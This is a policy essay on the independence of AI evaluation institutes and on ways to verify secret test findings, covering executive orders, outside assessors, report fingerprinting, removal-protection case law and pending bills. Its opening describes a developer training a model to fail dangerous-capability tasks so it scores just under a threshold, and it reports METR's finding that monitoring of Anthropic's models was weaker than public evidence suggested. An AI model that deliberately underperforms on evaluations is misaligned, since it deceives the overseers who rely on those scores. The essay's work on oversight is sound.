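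Test questions lose their value once developers see them. Suppose a model can solve 12 of 40 tasks, or 30%. If its developer trains it on 20 of the 40 until it solves all of those, and it still solves 30% of the other 20, it will score 65% without being much more capable. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could instead train it to fail the tasks. If the developer knew that officials treated 60% as dangerous, it could aim for 58%.

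These are good reasons to hide the details of attacks, the questions and perhaps the threshold, but weaker reasons to hide the result, especially as time passes. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had similar cyber ability to an American model four months older. Once the public can get a model that good, hiding the older model's score protects very little.

Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

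### What secrecy removes

Brand and Lambert could criticise CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag only because CAISI had published the score on each benchmark. They could not have checked the estimate if the report had been secret.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly for publishing evidence. She works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and investigates their developers, but writes in a personal capacity. She argues that outside scientists have different incentives from company staff because a catastrophe would harm them but they gain less from faster progress. Readers who can see the evidence can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Her argument concerns private investigators, but it applies at least as well to a government tester whose minister has a preferred answer. She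 accepts some limits on transparency, and METR did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's agents.

Readers of a secret report also can't check whether someone has changed it. When an institute publishes a finding, people save copies and can compare them with any later version. An official who controls the only copies of a secret report can change "exceeds the threshold" to "undetermined", and the testers who remember the original may break the law by telling a journalist.

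### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, a week before news broke that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

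| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What the benchmark contains and where the threshold lies | Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) |
| Whether a model meets the threshold | The NSA director, after consulting the national cyber director and others |
| Whether to submit a model | The developer |
| Which "trusted partners" get the model early | The developer and the government together |

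NIST, CAISI's parent, is only among the bodies that the three departments must consult.

The second row of the table reflects the most natural reading of an unclear passage. The order tells the departments to "determine the threshold" for designating a model, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Taken literally, this could mean that the director sets the threshold. The June letter from the Office of Senator Ted Budd offers another reading, in which the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The White House framework that might settle the matter is still unpublished.

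Developers who take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come much later. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order requires no licence or permit, so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model.

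The order does not require a public version of any assessment, or even a count of the models tested. One possible advantage is that the NSA is an intelligence agency, so ICD 203 should apply to its analytic reports on models, and its analysts can take complaints to an ombudsman. However, a bare decision on whether a model is "covered" might not count as an analytic report.

### The proposal for outside assessors

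In October Mingyan Liu objected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that, under this arrangement, the NSA director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. A mistake would either delay a harmless model at its developer's expense or let a dangerous one be released without the safeguards it needed. Developers might also stay away from a voluntary scheme if they could not check that the NSA treated their rivals the same way.

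The criticism is fair, although the NSA shares the first job with two other departments. Separating the two jobs completely would not help much if both offices answered to the same president and showed their work to nobody else.

Liu proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MITRE's national security center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The full plan is in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The Pentagon would assign each model to a suitable laboratory, and the developer would give that laboratory access directly. The laboratory would keep full logs and send a classified report rating the model on each standard as "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".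 The NSA director would still make the final decision.

The plan is modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and a federal official accepts or rejects the risk. Cloud companies usually choose and pay their own assessors. The government would fund Liu's laboratories instead, which should protect them better from industry pressure.

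The laboratories would have little protection against political pressure. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would also pay the laboratories and could send less work to one whose verdicts it disliked. But the written verdicts would still be useful. If laboratories found that six models exceeded the threshold and the director designated only two, an inspector general could ask about the other four.

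Liu suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, as a starting point until the Pentagon makes a formal estimate. Even the lowest figure is twice what Congress gives CAISI. The order provides no new money, and Liu proposes a smaller one-year pilot as a fallback.

The choice of trusted partners could also invite industry capture, because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage and the order sets no criteria for who gets it. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, founded in 2021, never published clear membership criteria, and its first members were mostly large companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. CISA's advisory committee later asked it to be more open about how to join.

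### The Pentagon's weapons testers

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether weapons work before the Pentagon buys them in bulk. Earlier weapons, including the M16 rifle, had failed in combat after too little testing.

The law governing the Pentagon's operational test office shows how secret findings can be handled. Under the U.S. Code, the office's director must send an annual report to the defence secretary and Congress at the same time, by 31 January, so the secretary cannot approve it first. If the report is classified or otherwise restricted, Congress must also receive a version with no restrictions on its release. Another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. A contractor that helped develop a weapon may not help set the criteria for its operational test, a rule that would also suit AI benchmarks.

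The office had tried restricting its findings before. One year it gave Congress a second, non-public report on the performance of major weapons. Lawmakers and the press objected, Congress intervened, and the office returned to a single public report the following year, according to Inside Defense.

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, believes this broke the law. The Pentagon called it a "proactive measure" for operational security. According to Defense News, an official said the concern was that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

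That is a serious argument, and it also applies to AI evaluations. An attacker might learn from twenty individually harmless reports which kinds of defence no model has yet beaten. But on 17 August, POGO could still open many of the reports on the same website by typing in their addresses. A foreign intelligence service could easily do the same, so the Pentagon's measure mainly inconvenienced ordinary readers.

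Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation by 26 August. Critics also pointed to a 2025 order from the defence secretary, after which the office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. The office had cut the number of weapons programmes it oversaw from 251 to 152.

The law gave critics a specific duty they could cite, though it did not stop the Pentagon from hiding the reports. The long record of publication helped more, because POGO could find the old reports and post its own links to them. Nobody could do the same for a classified evaluation that had never been public.

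### A reviewer who saw the hidden evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its own models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples Anthropic left out of the public one.

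In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

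Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. METR could correct this without publishing the examples, and a reviewer of a classified government evaluation could do the same.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and after it commented, METR made only minor changes that altered no conclusions. But a veto can mislead the public even if companies rarely use it. If five of ten reviews were harsh and companies blocked three of those, readers would see seven reviews, only two of them harsh.

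METR has since obtained better terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over METR's risk analysis (春夏冬 [Akinai], *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). But this access came with limits on what METR could publish. In the first resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the cuts, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

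### Six ways to check a secret finding

**Paired public and classified versions** would reveal that an official had buried a finding altogether, because the public version would be missing on its due date, but they would not reveal a slanted summary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more.

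**Reviewers with security clearance** could catch that kind of slant by comparing the two versions. They could also read the transcripts and find weak elicitation or cuts a company requested without good reason, so they would help against both political and industry pressure. METR has done similar work since 2025, when Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier risk report. METR checked that the cuts were justified and that the redacted evidence supported Anthropic's claims, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*.

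Each reviewer should publish a short statement on whether anything important to the conclusions is missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, needed only one sentence for this.

The reviewers do not need to read every report. If an official had altered two of an agency's 20 secret reports, reviewers who checked five at random would have a 45% chance of picking at least one altered report, and checking ten would raise the chance to 76%. However, the government can withdraw a reviewer's security clearance, as it has done to intelligence officers. Congress could appoint some of the reviewers and require written reasons for any withdrawal, which would make retaliation more visible but would not prevent it.

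**Delayed release** would eventually expose almost any change to the text, whether an official or a company had asked for it. But the release comes too late to affect the decision at hand, and an official who expects to leave office first may not care. The delay should depend on the material. An institute could release attack details once the flaw is fixed and scores after a year, while some biological details might have to stay secret indefinitely. The institute should set the release date when it classifies the report, so that keeping it secret for longer requires a named person to make a new decision.

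**Publishing the methods without the test questions** lets outsiders spot an unfair comparison. Even for a classified test, an institute could disclose conditions such as how many days of testing and how large a computing budget each model got, and how often two scorers agreed. Readers could then see that a developer had allowed only three days of testing, or that a minister's favoured model had received twice the computing budget. They would still have to trust that the testers followed the method and reported the scores correctly.

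**Notice to legislators** is a safeguard against officials who delay or overrule a finding. Within a week of finishing a secret evaluation, the testers could send its main result simultaneously to the minister and to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees. The notice should also name any developer that refused access or withdrew it early. Legislators cannot reveal classified results, and few have the staff to judge a cyber test. But unlike journalists, they can question the official in a closed hearing and hold up funding.

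**A time-stamped cryptographic fingerprint** would reveal direct manipulation. The testers would hash the finished report with a standard function such as SHA-256, as an institute could do to register a test plan, and publish the resulting code that day. With a fingerprint from 8 July and the original text, readers could have confirmed exactly what CAISI changed in its GLM-5.2 assessment before releasing it.

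Short texts are easy to guess. If the testers fingerprinted only one of Liu's three verdicts, anyone could calculate the codes for all three and see which one matched. The testers should therefore add a long random string to the text before fingerprinting it, and keep that string secret until they release it with the report.

The second problem is that a fingerprint of the whole report cannot verify a version with paragraphs blacked out. The testers can solve this by fingerprinting each paragraph separately, with its own random string, and publishing the list of fingerprints. Readers of a partly declassified report could then check every paragraph they can see and count the ones still missing.

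A fingerprint does not show that a finding is right, and it cannot reveal pressure that came before it, so the testers should take it before any manager, minister or company sees the draft. If officials revise the report for a good reason, the institute can publish a second fingerprint beside the first, and a reviewer with clearance can compare the two texts even if the public never sees either.

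## Can a law make an institute independent?

A law can require an evaluation institute to publish its findings and can make its funding steadier. In the United States, though, Congress can probably no longer stop the president from dismissing the head of an institute that also regulates, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may dismiss such officials at will. The British Parliament faces no such limit, but it has never passed a law on UK AISI.

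### How close should testers be to ministers?

Sherman Kent wanted intelligence analysts to keep their distance from policymakers so that they stayed objective, but he wrote in 1949 that they also needed enough contact to know what to work on. Robert Gates warned that analysis done at a distance goes unread. Curlee, who has worked on both sides of the boundary, cites Mark Lowenthal's comparison of it to a semipermeable membrane. Questions and information should pass freely between analysts and policymakers, but analysts should not advocate policy, and policymakers should not change analysts' conclusions.

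UK AISI does well by Gates's standard. According to Transformer, it contributes to British regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. One of its leaders also advises the government, so its reports will probably be read.

Kent would probably have worried about the same arrangement. Suppose a prime minister's adviser recommends an AI tutor for every school, and the institute the adviser helps run then finds that children can easily get around the tutor's safeguards. An honest report would make the adviser's recommendation look bad. The institute could keep the contact and reduce the risk by letting the adviser brief ministers on the finding but not edit or approve it.

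CAISI's experience in 2026 shows that an institute can be distant from policy decisions and still lack independence. Politico, as cited by Transformer, named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions about Anthropic's Mythos model, and none of them worked at CAISI. The center's tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome, but the administration stopped it from publishing anyway.

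American law already gives transportation accident investigators both independence and influence. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not write safety rules, and Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. The transportation secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board makes to the department, and explain any refusal. A similar duty would have required the Commerce Department to explain how the center's tests related to its export controls against Anthropic.

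### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

In March 2025 Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, a president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these in his letters to them. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, but overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

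The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court counted all three as executive. The three dissenters thought the majority had misread the history. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "egregiously wrong" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

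On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while her lawsuit continued. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The Court held that she was entitled to some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond, and a deadline for doing so. Trump could still try again to remove her if he followed a proper procedure.

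The two decisions differ because of the history of central banking. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress set up to operate independently of the president. No AI institute has such a tradition, since the oldest are three years old. An institute could borrow the Court's practical argument that a central bank must appear independent as well as be independent. Readers who suspect interference will discount an evaluation even if nobody changed it. But that argument would probably not be enough without the history.

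### Would a body that only reports be treated differently?

A law might be able to make an institute independent. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) quotes the one part of the 1935 decision that the Court left standing, under which the president's removal power need not extend to an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". An institute that tests models and publishes the scores might fit that description, because it does not order anyone to do anything. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) also distinguished gathering and publishing information, which Congress can assign to its own committees, from enforcing the law.

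But the Court declined in *Slaughter* to define the limits of executive power, and the dissenters warned that the ruling could apply to the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and cannot issue regulations. Dissenters have a reason to describe a ruling broadly, so their warning is weak evidence by itself. Trump's removal of a National Transportation Safety Board member in May 2025 is better evidence of how the administration would act. He evidently believes he can remove members of investigative bodies.

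The American center would also be a poor test case. Besides testing models, it negotiates agreements with companies and advances American interests in international standards work, and a court could easily call those tasks executive. Congress would have to remove them to give a protected director the best chance in court.

The legal effect of a finding could matter as much as the list of tasks. If a law created a director who only tests models and publishes the results, a court might uphold a rule that the director can be fired only for misconduct. If the law also banned the sale of any model the director rated as dangerous, the rating would bind private companies, and the job protection would probably fail. In 2020, before *Slaughter*, the Court struck down such protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator.

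A less senior director might be safer from the president. The Court did not decide whether presidents can directly remove "inferior officers", who work under someone the president appoints. Older cases let Congress limit the removal of some of these officers who had narrow duties and made no policy. Those cases might still apply if the head of NIST appointed the chief evaluator, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* has put them in doubt.

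Anyone drafting a bill should therefore assume that the president can dismiss the institute's head, and write rules that would also bind the replacement.

### What Congress can still require

**A duty to publish** would be such a rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules on how agencies do their work. A duty on one institute is narrower than those rules, but Congress already places such a duty on the Pentagon's weapons testers. The wording of the duty affects who can enforce it. In 1998 the Court let voters sue for information that they said a statute entitled the public to see. A duty to publish may therefore be easier to enforce than a duty to report to a committee.

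Congress can also set qualifications for the director and require the Senate to confirm the president's choice. After Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience in emergency management. These rules affect who becomes director but not how long that person stays. A confirmation requirement can also leave the post vacant for months, so the law should specify who serves as acting director, preferably a career scientist from the institute.

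**Notice of removals** would let legislators learn of a dismissal promptly. Curlee proposes written notice to Congress when an administration removes the chair of the National Intelligence Council or one of its senior officers. She also wants the intelligence committees to receive a written explanation, with any dissent preserved, when intelligence is retracted or substantially revised. Both rules would suit an evaluation institute. A president's lawyers would find it harder to attack a rule requiring notice on the day of a dismissal than one requiring a 30-day waiting period, because the waiting period delays the dismissal itself.

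If a board runs the institute, a law could also set its voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, before an agency acts. It warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all. If an evaluation institute's board had to vote to publish, a minority could use them to block every awkward report.

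Congress could reverse the rule, so that a report came out automatically unless four of the five members voted to withhold it. If the president's party held three seats, it would need the vote of at least one member outside the party to withhold a report. If the president removed the other two members, the remaining three could not withhold anything. The president could still fill the empty seats with allies, but Senate confirmation would take time.

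Multi-year funding would make it harder for officials to punish an institute by cutting its next budget. CAISI's $10 million from Congress comes through annual spending laws, so an unwelcome finding in spring could affect budget negotiations that summer. Congress could instead make the money available for three or five years.

Even secure funding does little good if the institute's head refuses to use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not need an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, announced that it would not take its next payment. A funding law should therefore set a minimum level of testing as well as a budget.

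Underfunding can also weaken an institute without anyone intending it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a compulsory evaluation by CAISI would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. If developers released 24 major models a year and CAISI could test eight, someone would have to decide which 16 went untested. An official who wanted to spare a company could leave its model out and blame the budget.

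Finally, Congress could put the testers under its own control. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that this official cannot exercise executive power, because Congress controls removal. An AI testing institute set up the same way could publish findings but not license models.

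It would also be further from the officials who make decisions, which was Gates's concern, and would have to negotiate its own access to unreleased models. It would still be exposed to politics, because legislators can cut its budget too. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science for more than two decades.

### Five American bills

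None of the main proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must start again.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Location | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | House Science Committee took it up in late June | NIST, with a study of moving the center | No new power over developers |
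| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Licenses and oversees private auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill, without a formal Republican sponsor | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private bodies evaluate; government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private bodies evaluate; release requires approval |
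| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluates; the secretary can block release |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing work into law. Transformer argues that this would help protect the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to close. The claim about closure is plausible, but the claim about political influence is less so, because Trump dismissed the commissioner of labor statistics even though the law gave her a four-year term. The bill would authorise $20 million, twice what Congress now provides but less than a quarter of what IFP estimates the center needs for its full list of tasks. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule kept the bill below a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

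The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million in spending, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors but would not have to follow their recommendations. In *Congress Should Do Something*, legal researcher Bullock (2026) calls the Act the best federal framework proposed up to that point, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

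Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan based the first FRONTIER Act on the draft's core and introduced it on 23 July, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan's revised version no longer has Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three newest bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. If officials could block a model without a fixed standard to apply, the decision would depend more on their judgment, and companies would have more to gain by lobbying them.

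The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing. The White House is also taking this approach, and its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors.

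The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use and before release, which would remove much of a developer's control over access. The center could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. The Commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

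Working inside a company can make an evaluator too sympathetic to it. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Moving evaluators between companies every few months would reduce that risk, though they would lose some knowledge of the models with each move.

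Hashim and colleagues mention no clause in the three newest bills on who may publish a government finding, how testers can record a dissent, or when staff with ties to a developer must stand aside. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions no such clause in the SAFE AI Act either. The bills' detailed texts may cover these points, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still asking experts for comments on theirs. The Great American AI Act would bar AI companies from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), but this requirement doesn't apply to the government's own testers.

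Such clauses matter most in the SAFE AI Act, because a politician, the secretary, would decide whether to block a model that government staff had tested. If the staff's finding stayed secret, outsiders could not tell whether the secretary had followed it. The bill could require the secretary to publish the finding with each decision and to explain why if the two differ.

Several of the proposals would also move the center or its work out of NIST. Supporters argue that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety testing. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, but each of these has its own stake in the results. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department buys their models and has quarrelled with Anthropic over how it may use them. NIST at least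 specializes in measurement, and moving the center directly under a cabinet secretary could make interference easier.

### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI has no founding statute. Ministers created it as part of a department, so they can merge, rename or close it without asking Parliament. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A law is therefore unlikely to settle the institute's position soon.

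Parliament could protect the institute's head from dismissal, since British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament the way American courts can strike down a federal law. It has already given similar protection to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. The chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss the office's chair, and a 2011 law gives the office complete discretion over how it does its work.

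The office also has plenty of influence. It works closely with Treasury officials and publishes its main forecasts alongside the government's budget. The law forbids it from assessing alternative policies, which helps keep it from becoming an advocate. UK AISI could likewise work closely with officials before it reaches a finding, while keeping full control over the finding. Ministers could still cut its budget, so Parliament would need to monitor its funding as well.

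The European AI Office has strong powers but little independence from the European Commission. The Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024, and it has no separate legal existence. The AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but does not make the AI Office independent of the commissioners. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which should protect an evaluation from pressure by the French or German government, but does not protect it from a commissioner who wants to attract AI investment or avoid a trade dispute with the United States. The scientific panel has no specific power to investigate such interference.

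### Would regulatory power increase the pressure on findings?

Giving an institute the power to block a model's release would probably increase the pressure on its findings, because more would depend on each one. If a model would earn its developer $100 million a week, a four-week block would cost the developer $400 million. That is 20 times the budget that the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise for CAISI, and the developer could afford to dispute every task in the evaluation.

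Legal thresholds would give critics of an institute's findings plenty to dispute. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. No test measures that directly, so evaluators would have to infer it from scores on much smaller tasks. A company's lawyers, or a minister friendly to the company, could challenge each step of that inference.

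The dispute over Anthropic's models in summer 2026 shows that pressure falls on whoever makes the decision. Transformer reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access, while another White House official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. They had little reason to press CAISI, which could not decide anything. If CAISI's score had automatically blocked or released the models, some of them would presumably have tried to influence how it was calculated.

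Regulatory power would also remove some of the present pressure. Testers with a legal right to access models would not have to soften their findings on one model to keep their access to the next. A regulator has to justify its decisions, too. Companies can challenge the European Commission's AI Act fines in the EU's courts, so the AI Office has a strong reason to keep complete logs and record why it rejected other explanations. But a company would rarely go to court because a finding was too lenient, so this check works better against harsh errors than lenient ones.

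Congress could keep most of these benefits by giving testing and the power to block releases to different bodies. The testing body would have a right of access to the models and would publish its results. The regulator would decide whether to block a release and would have to respond to the findings in writing. Testers would still face pressure from people who wanted a particular decision, but the regulator could no longer quietly change the results to fit that decision. The split might also help the testing body in court after *Slaughter*, because that body would not enforce anything, although a compulsory right of access would weaken that argument.

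Companies can exert influence much earlier, while lawmakers are still deciding what powers to create. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Under such a law, a developer would have less reason to pressure the testers, because an unwelcome finding could do the company little harm.
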